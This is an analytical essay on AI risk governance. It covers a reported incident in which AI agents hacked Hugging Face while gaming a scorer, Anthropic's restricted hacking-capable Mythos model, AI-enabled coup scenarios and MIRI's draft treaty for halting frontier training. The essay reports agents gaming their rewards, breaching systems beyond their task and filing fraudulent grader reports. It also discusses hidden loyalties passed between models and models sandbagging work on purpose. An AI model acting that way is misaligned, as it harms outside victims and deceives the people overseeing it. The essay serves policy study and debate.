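The July attack fits that pattern, but imperfectly. Hugging Face's defences worked within days, whereas OpenAI took months to discover some of its other cases. Many of the attacking agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and METR does not know why, so the defenders may have been lucky as well as competent. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, so their clumsiness is weak evidence of how well they could hide from people if they tried.

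Sceptics also argue that AI will spread slowly. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. Each stage takes time, and there is a big gap between a capable model and a useful product. On this view, a laboratory breakthrough does not put AI in charge of power grids or armies overnight, and institutions can adapt as the technology spreads.

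But the prototype reached Hugging Face without anyone having to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Slow adoption no longer does much to delay harm that agents can do over the internet from inside a laboratory, but it still delays harm that requires AI to run factories or weapons, unless governments and companies hand those over quickly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also objects that a gradual impact would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies.

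The objection to extrapolation seems stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that hacking has unusual properties that let agents do it on their own, so skill at hacking does not imply an endless list of other dangers. They recommend separate defences against specific risks, such as biological weapons and military AI. But such defences cover only dangers somebody has thought of, and OpenAI had not expected its isolated agents to organise. Still, worry about unforeseen dangers gives a government little idea of what to do, while a specific defence is useful whichever side is right.

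Brookings made an earlier version of the sceptics' case in July 2025. It accepted that misalignment was a real problem but considered superintelligence remote, and wanted policymakers to spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms. It argued that exponential growth cannot continue for ever and that the industry had already run into diminishing returns from larger training runs. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, for reasons that included difficulty with long-term planning.

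Much of this is now out of date. In July, hundreds of agents pursued shared projects for days, which is hard to reconcile with a serious weakness in planning. Brookings also said that AI systems do only what people tell them to do. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, although they were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set for them. The incident is closer to the essay's own example of the racing-game agent. The argument about priorities remains more plausible, since extinction can be possible without its prevention being the best use of next year's budget. But better isolation, monitoring and prompt notice to victims would help with both kinds of harm, so the two priorities compete less than they did.

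Other critics distrust the people telling the story. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. This distrust is partly justified, because talk of an AI that "went rogue" draws attention away from the company that ran it with reduced safeguards. But the main facts do not depend on OpenAI's wording, because Hugging Face described the attack before OpenAI did and METR read the transcripts. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run, which seems too expensive a step to take for publicity.

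### Evidence that would separate the two views

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, serious incidents should become rarer as companies adopt known controls, even as models grow more capable. But incidents should recur in forms that those controls miss if the alignment problem is as hard as Amodei fears. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic and blocked live internet access during both. But on 6 October, one of its automatic graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI published that case within ten days rather than months, which suggests that detection has improved even though the misbehaviour continues.

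A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so counting published cases will not be enough. Investigators would need to know how many incidents occur per thousand runs and how many the monitors miss, which they could estimate by planting misbehaviour and seeing how much the monitors catch.

The agents' motives matter too. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation of what drove the agents. METR's August study did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by giving agents impossible tasks and increasingly harmful ways to cheat. If nearly all of them stopped once people could get hurt, greater capability would be less frightening than Amodei suggests. If they kept cheating, or began to hide their reasoning from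 human monitors, the continuity hypothesis would look much weaker.

Amodei's date is harder to check because he predicts what agents could do rather than what they will do, so an internet that still works in September 2027 would not prove him wrong. A better test would put a large group of agents on a simulated network against defenders with equally capable AI and measure how long the agents kept control of the machines they took.

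## Claude Mythos Preview and the power of a company that holds a model back

In April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. Restricting a model protects people from strangers who would misuse it, but it also gives the company, and anyone it gives access to, an ability that others lack. Some researchers think this advantage could become as serious a danger as misuse.

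### Who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April. The model was good at hacking because it was good at understanding and changing complex software. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases closely, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, with "some in every major operating system and web browser".

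Anthropic offered the model only to members of a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners. Three are the big cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The others are Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners used the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's, without receiving its weights. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meaning here that defenders get a capability before attackers do.

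Anthropic chose the partners. Some, including Amazon and Google, were investors in Anthropic, although any sensible list of defenders would probably have included those two anyway.

Some US government agencies soon asked to join, even though Anthropic was feuding with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and compute, and that the National Security Agency was using the model at the time. On 2 June Anthropic went further than that plan and announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of "close collaboration" with the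 government and others before the announcement. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release despite the restrictions. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group got in through the contractor rather than a Glasswing partner, so even a single company can have many people who might give outsiders access to its model.

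### How big the jump was

A company can easily exaggerate the abilities of a model that outsiders cannot use. One sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped" for this reason. Anthropic did let some outsiders test the model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

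The broadest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some people saw little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

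The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

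So the jump was real, but Anthropic's advantage was narrower than its announcement suggested. Measuring against the trend, Epoch AI estimated that the leading rival was four or five months behind at writing exploits. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### General release and a government order

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Mythos 5, which the company offered to Glasswing partners, was the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of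 sessions triggered them. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, but did not find one. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule such methods out, and that it aimed to make them take enough time and effort that they could be caught.

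A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said that months of work had made its safeguards strong enough. Both statements may have been honest, since the company could have finished its tests in between. But Anthropic largely decided when the model was safe for the public, and it earned money from the release.

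Three days later the government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did so anyway, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying.

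Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the method had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot to lose, and the government may have had stronger evidence than the company knew.

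The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored both models. Access to the two still differs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security and life science organisations can use the newest Mythos model, while the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Nothing in this history suggests that Anthropic abused its position. The worry is that a less scrupulous company or official could abuse a much more capable model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how this might happen.

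Forethought starts from the premise that rulers need other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to join in, and a president who ignores a court needs officials who will carry out the orders. Any of these people can refuse or warn others. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check, and Forethought describes three ways a small group could exploit that.

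- Leaders could make AI workers openly loyal to themselves. Suppose an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. In some situations the robots will follow an illegal order. Leaders could push for such a design during a war, when few people would want to delay the robots over a hypothetical coup.
- A company's chief executive could give AI systems a hidden loyalty. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order it to build a successor that secretly serves one person. That successor could pass the loyalty on to the next model, until an army buys a descendant that has learned to pass every inspection.
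- A few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. They could use them to break into military robots, to design weapons in a factory with no human staff, or to plan a political campaign that no opponent could match.

These methods reinforce one another. An executive with sole access to the best research models would find it easier to give AI systems a loyalty that no auditor could detect, and those systems could deliberately do worse work for everyone else. The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions because the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

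Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, because a would-be ruler would then have obedient AI. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed at first, and the AI might then take power for itself.

The argument depends on AI much more capable than today's, working in place of soldiers, officials and researchers, and on the plotters being far ahead of everyone else. Mythos Preview met neither condition, since it could not run a government and its rivals were months behind. But a few months could matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. Mythos Preview also gave Anthropic exclusive knowledge on a smaller scale. A company that finds thousands of flaws in other people's systems knows how to break into those systems until somebody fixes the flaws, and by June Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the slow part of the work.

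### Capabilities that never leave the company

Outsiders at least knew that Mythos Preview existed, but a company could use a stronger model for its own work and tell nobody. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can. One risk it describes is that a company could accumulate power without limits and without anyone noticing.

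Most safety policies in early 2025 focused on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares these tests with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the buyer. But an AI model can do harm before anyone buys it, as the Hugging Face attack later showed. A test just before release also comes too late to reveal what executives have done with the model over the previous six months.

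### One, five or fifty holders

Any organisation that holds a dangerous capability could have an accident or let a criminal in, so there are more chances of this with fifty holders than with one. But if only one organisation holds the capability, nobody else has the means to stop it from abusing that capability. Forethought therefore recommends sharing dangerous capabilities among several trusted parties, rather than leaving them with a single actor or making them available to the whole public.

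A simple calculation shows when each number would be safest. Suppose that N organisations hold the capability, and that over some period each has a probability p of causing a disaster through an accident, a leak or a rogue employee. Each also has a 5% chance of being led by someone who tries to seize power. Every other holder has a probability d of stopping that attempt, so the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − d)^(N − 1). If all these events are independent, the probability of at least one disaster or successful seizure is:

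1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 − 0.05 × (1 − d)^(N − 1))^N

The inputs in this table are invented.

| Assumptions | One holder | Five holders | Fifty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, d = 50% | 6.9% | 11.0% | 63.6% |
| p = 0.5%, d = 50% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 22.2% |
| p = 0.01%, d = 10% | 5.0% | 15.4% | 1.9% |

Having only one holder is safest when accidents and leaks are common, as they might be for a model that can design a pandemic virus. The argument for a single holder also requires that the holder be unlikely to abuse its position, because the calculation includes no other check on it.

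Five holders are safest when each can keep the capability secure and has a good chance of stopping the others. If that chance, d, falls from 50% to 10%, five holders are much worse than one, because there are five possible plotters and they barely restrain each other.

Having fifty holders is safest when a leak would do almost no harm, perhaps because defenders have already fixed the flaws that a hacking model could exploit. Even if each of the other 49 independently has only a 10% chance of stopping one holder's plot, the plot succeeds less than 1% of the time.

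The table counts every bad outcome equally, which favours a single holder. With p at 2%, five holders become safer than one if a seizure of power is slightly more than twice as bad as an accident. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be far worse than a wave of cyberattacks therefore has reason to prefer several holders, unless a leak could kill billions of people.

The least realistic assumption is that the companies are independent. Five companies that must all obey the same president may provide no check on that president. If all five rely on one supplier's AI, they could also inherit the same hidden loyalty.

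Not every user counts as a holder, either. The roughly 50 original members of Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws, but Anthropic kept the weights and could cut any of them off. In June it disabled Mythos 5 for all of them at once. Such users add some risk of leaks, though less than if each had a copy, and they do little to restrain the company. If Anthropic had planted a hidden loyalty in the model, the members would have had no good way to find it.

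### Safeguards against the people in charge

Rules for how a company may use its own models are the easiest safeguard to introduce. Apollo Research recommends internal usage policies and bodies to oversee them. Forethought would also train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a hidden loyalty, and would keep logs for reviewers to check afterwards. A chief executive could scrap these rules, but if the company had published them, staff and outsiders might notice. Forethought also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even rules a determined leader could remove might prevent some attempts.

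Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties if they had access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. One inexpensive measure is to calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and store it in several places. If someone altered the model later, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added during training, and an auditor with much weaker AI than the company's might also miss it. Some 2026 plans to slow AI development would place evaluators inside the companies permanently.

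How access should be shared depends on the capability. Forethought would give hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, which is close to what Anthropic did a year later. It would share strategic advice widely, including with every political party, and let both employees and auditors use the models that do AI research. It says no company should develop powerful weapons without supervision by several government bodies. Glasswing covers only hacking tools. Anthropic keeps the usage records, so it is the main judge of whether anyone is misusing the model.

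Government oversight could make these measures compulsory. Forethought wants both the executive and legislators from all major parties to receive information. It also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and it wants no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup.

### When the government holds the model

Government oversight is a weak safeguard if the government itself abuses the model. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Unlike a company's chief executive, a president already commands an army and can demand access to the model on grounds of national security.

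The dispute over Mythos shows how this might begin. Before the model came out, Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). In June the government sent a letter cutting off the company's newest models. Each could check the other, but the government had much more power. Forethought hopes that contracts will limit what officials can do with AI, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But a supplier may find it hard to insist on those terms if the same government can stop it from selling its main product.

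A government has restraints that companies lack, including elections, courts and a legislature. These work only if judges and legislators know what the executive is doing, and secrecy about a dangerous model would keep many of them from finding out. Putting all frontier development into one national project would make this worse, because no rival developer could examine its models or give the legislature an independent opinion. A single world project would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Forethought accepts that one project could reduce racing and protect model weights better, but it would support centralising only if other dangers made that necessary, and then with oversight by the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries.

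## A draft treaty to halt the path to superintelligence

Forethought's safeguards assume that companies or governments will keep building more capable models. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop them. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published it in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

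The draft treaty's premise comes from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues do not try to prove this claim because they think a much lower risk would justify the agreement. They add that people who worry more about mass unemployment or war than about misalignment might support it too.

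If anyone's superintelligence could kill everyone, the halt has to be worldwide. The guesses given earlier were that a rival would need about six months to reach the present frontier if the US halted alone, and perhaps a couple of years if the US and China halted without enforcement elsewhere. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to build a superintelligence. The first guess fits the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. The second has less evidence, since no third country has a developer close to the frontier.

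### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and both countries would have to consent to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, send inspectors and update the technical rules. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

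Other countries could join but would have little say, since the council could amend the agreement without their votes. The council might admit more members later. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they doubt that either leading power would accept less control. The draft leaves checking largely to American and Chinese intelligence services, whereas an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave more of it to a central authority.

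Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept it as a state. The draft's solution is modeled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and lets international inspectors in under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

Requiring consent from both powers has a serious drawback. The council would have to unanimously approve each "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other side could respond by leaving the agreement. The two leading powers would therefore keep to the agreement mostly because each was spying on the other and both feared a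 new race.

### Which models would be illegal

The main limits apply to training compute, measured in FLOP.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
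| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft treaty restricts training by scale. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in 2025 because better methods would make later models of the same scale more capable.

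For comparison, *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Developers would need a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not go above 10²⁷.

| Model | Training compute | Under MIRI's draft | Under the compute limits in *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, at 4 times the limit | No licence needed |
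| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | About 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, at 5 times the limit | No licence needed |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned, at 940 times the limit | Licence needed, just below the ban |

The last cell makes *A Narrow Path* look more permissive than it is, because the plan also limits processing speed to 10¹⁹ operations per second. About 10,000 H100s reach that speed, and at normal efficiency they would need roughly seven years for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. MIRI's draft is still much stricter. It would ban training a model like R1, which is almost two years old and which anyone can download.

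The draft would ban new training runs but let people keep using existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 had passed 10²⁵. An agreement signed today would leave GPT-6 Astra in service, and one signed later would leave more capable models in service too.

### Controlling chips and research

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors could not just wait for developers to report their training runs. The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at high efficiency. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

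Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups of chips, starting with the largest. Big data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. A university might have to move its chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as many cloud customers already do. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips.

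At the monitored sites, inspectors would try to tell whether chips were training models or running them. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so chips connected by slow cables could run models but not train large ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Limits on chips alone would fail as training methods improved. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. At the 60-fold annual rate suggested on MIRI's website, the same drop would take a little over one year. A single advance can also cut the compute needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern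 language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

The draft would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites
- designs for better AI chips
- better ways to manufacture AI chips

Some of this work could continue under supervision. Members would have to ban the rest, and nobody in their countries could fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

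A country that broke the rules, or tried to build superintelligence outside the agreement, would first face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the project's hardware. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. This condition might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to it after deciding to leave.

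### The numbers that have to stay small

The treaty's design depends on AI development being concentrated. One chip manufacturer and three memory makers dominate the supply of AI chips, two countries lead in building models, and most chips are in a limited number of large buildings. Claim 5 is based on these facts, which still mostly hold.

The draft also depends on there being few people to monitor. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and rounded up to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. They think a few hundred are critical. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget. However, around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so the estimate depends on how much skill a forbidden project would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that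 thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

This looks like the weakest of the draft's numbers now, because AI has started to do some of the research and the draft would let companies keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues recognised that inspectors would find it much harder to catch an existing model doing forbidden research than to catch somebody training a new one. In August 2025 they thought models were probably not capable enough for this to matter. An agreement signed today would probably also need rules on how people use models, which would be more intrusive than rules on training.

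### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's draft and *A Narrow Path*, and examines where enforcement would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that shares MIRI's concern about extinction. Inspectors would have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips from disappearing, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first task is feasible because inspectors can cut the power to a building, and the second because there are only a few factories to watch. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

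This table combines their analysis with Scher and colleagues' calculations of how quickly each site could break the ban.

| Size of hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy it is to find from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites can usually spot the unusual cooling equipment, unless somebody disguises it |
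| 1,000 | 12 days | The cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | It fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

The boundary at 10,000 comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, intelligence agencies may do better. But a site that a government is actively hiding may also be harder to find than the ordinary data centres in the test, whose owners were not trying to hide them.

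In a year, a hidden site near that boundary, with 10,000 H100s, could do between an eighth and a third of the computing that went into GPT-6 Astra, depending on the efficiency assumed. That is over a hundred times the proposed ban's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's AI chips cannot be traced to an owner, enough in principle for many such sites.

If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, any hidden stock would shrink over time, because chips wear out and nobody could replace them. The people who build and run a secret site could also inform on it, and the draft offers asylum to those who do. But if training methods kept improving, the same hidden chips would become more dangerous each year, so the limits on research are more necessary than they may seem.

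*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) looks for methods that would work even against states determined to cheat, but it considers only thousands of chips running for months. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably spot. Foreign inspectors would mostly have to trust the local police to use sales records and tips to find groups of chips that small.

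With present technology, inspectors can enter a known data centre, count its chips, install cameras, measure the power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They cannot yet rely on the chips to report their location and activity accurately. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips that can resist secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Adding such features to existing chips might take another year or two. Scher and Thiergart also want early work on chips that can run models but not train them.

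Until then, inspectors from a rival power would need to be permanently stationed in commercial data centres and perhaps military ones. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but a military site is the most obvious place to cheat.

### What START shows

Scher and colleagues take many of their ideas from arms control, especially START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Each side agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which meant phasing out more than 4,000 warheads. The two countries exchanged the locations of their weapons, shared nearly all the data that missiles transmitted during tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

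This is good evidence that rivals who distrust each other can let each other's inspectors into military sites and accept limits below what they already have. It also answers the objection that no great power would agree to such intrusive inspections.

START is much weaker evidence that a halt on AI would work. Missiles belong to governments and have one purpose, while private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. A dozen hidden warheads would also hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands each, but if MIRI is right about the danger, one successful secret AI project would be enough to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues partly agree, writing that precedents show a measure is possible but not that it will be effective.

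A treaty could also come too late. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation and another three to enter into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, and the thresholds in the first draft would be useless by the time countries signed the treaty. Governments have, however, acted faster in emergencies.

A treaty can fail because countries leave it or never join, as has happened with nuclear arms treaties. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them too after leaving. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear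 weapons, but that many exceptions to a ban on superintelligence would be disastrous.

### Benefits, freedom and science

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the benefits that better AI could bring. The exemptions for medicine and other special uses would preserve some of them, but many of AI's recent gains have come from general-purpose models, the kind the draft would freeze.

Whether the halt is justified depends partly on its length. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. A halt that completely removed a 10% risk would then save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 13 years. A longer halt would be justified if superintelligence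 prevented fewer deaths, or if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent. But thirty years of waiting would be hard to justify if it merely postponed the same risk.

Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Some people at AI companies hope to need much less time by having AI systems do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. That seems a good reason not to rely on the plan, though it does not show that the plan would fail. Scher and colleagues' conditions for ending the halt include a record of success in alignment research over years, but the council would have to judge when that condition had been met.

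Critics also fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. It would give officials a register of chips, the power to supervise training and a list of researchers to watch. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They reply to critics that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

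This argument is strong against doing nothing but weaker against less drastic alternatives, such as the audits and shared access that Forethought recommends. The agreement would also give two governments a lasting veto over everyone else's AI, and both could claim secrecy for much of how they used it. MIRI suggests limiting the authorities' powers and making their work more transparent. Those safeguards seem as important as the cameras, but the draft describes them in much less detail.

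The restrictions on science also raise questions about free speech and enforcement. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the classification of encryption as a military export until 1996, but the government failed to stop the mathematics from spreading.

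Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would shrink the field even if some people ignored it. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. These measures would probably slow progress a good deal, but they would not stop a small group with ordinary computers and a really new idea. Scher and colleagues agree that such groups would be difficult to detect.

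### China and the countries that stay outside

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. That independence is unlikely in China, where regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party, both of which might want a successful AI company to keep operating.

Local governments are another difficulty, because officials gain from the growth and prestige that a leading company brings. During a 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A company could also use loopholes, such as training several models just under the threshold and then merging them.

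China's civil nuclear industry suggests a better approach. Its regulators also lack independence, but they are competent and work alongside international inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise rely on central inspection teams and outside checks rather than on independent regulators.

MIRI's draft is closer to this, since American inspectors would work in Chinese data centres and approve the larger training runs. It is still vulnerable where it relies on domestic authorities, especially in the search for small groups of chips. A more basic problem is that China's interests could change. China still needs foreign chips and equipment, and would have less to lose by leaving once it could make its own. The United States is similarly tempted now, because a halt would give up its lead.

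MIRI proposes rewards for joining the treaty and penalties for staying outside it. Members would share computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips, and members might refuse to import their AI services. Members would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from moving abroad, because a few of them could make a big difference to a small programme.

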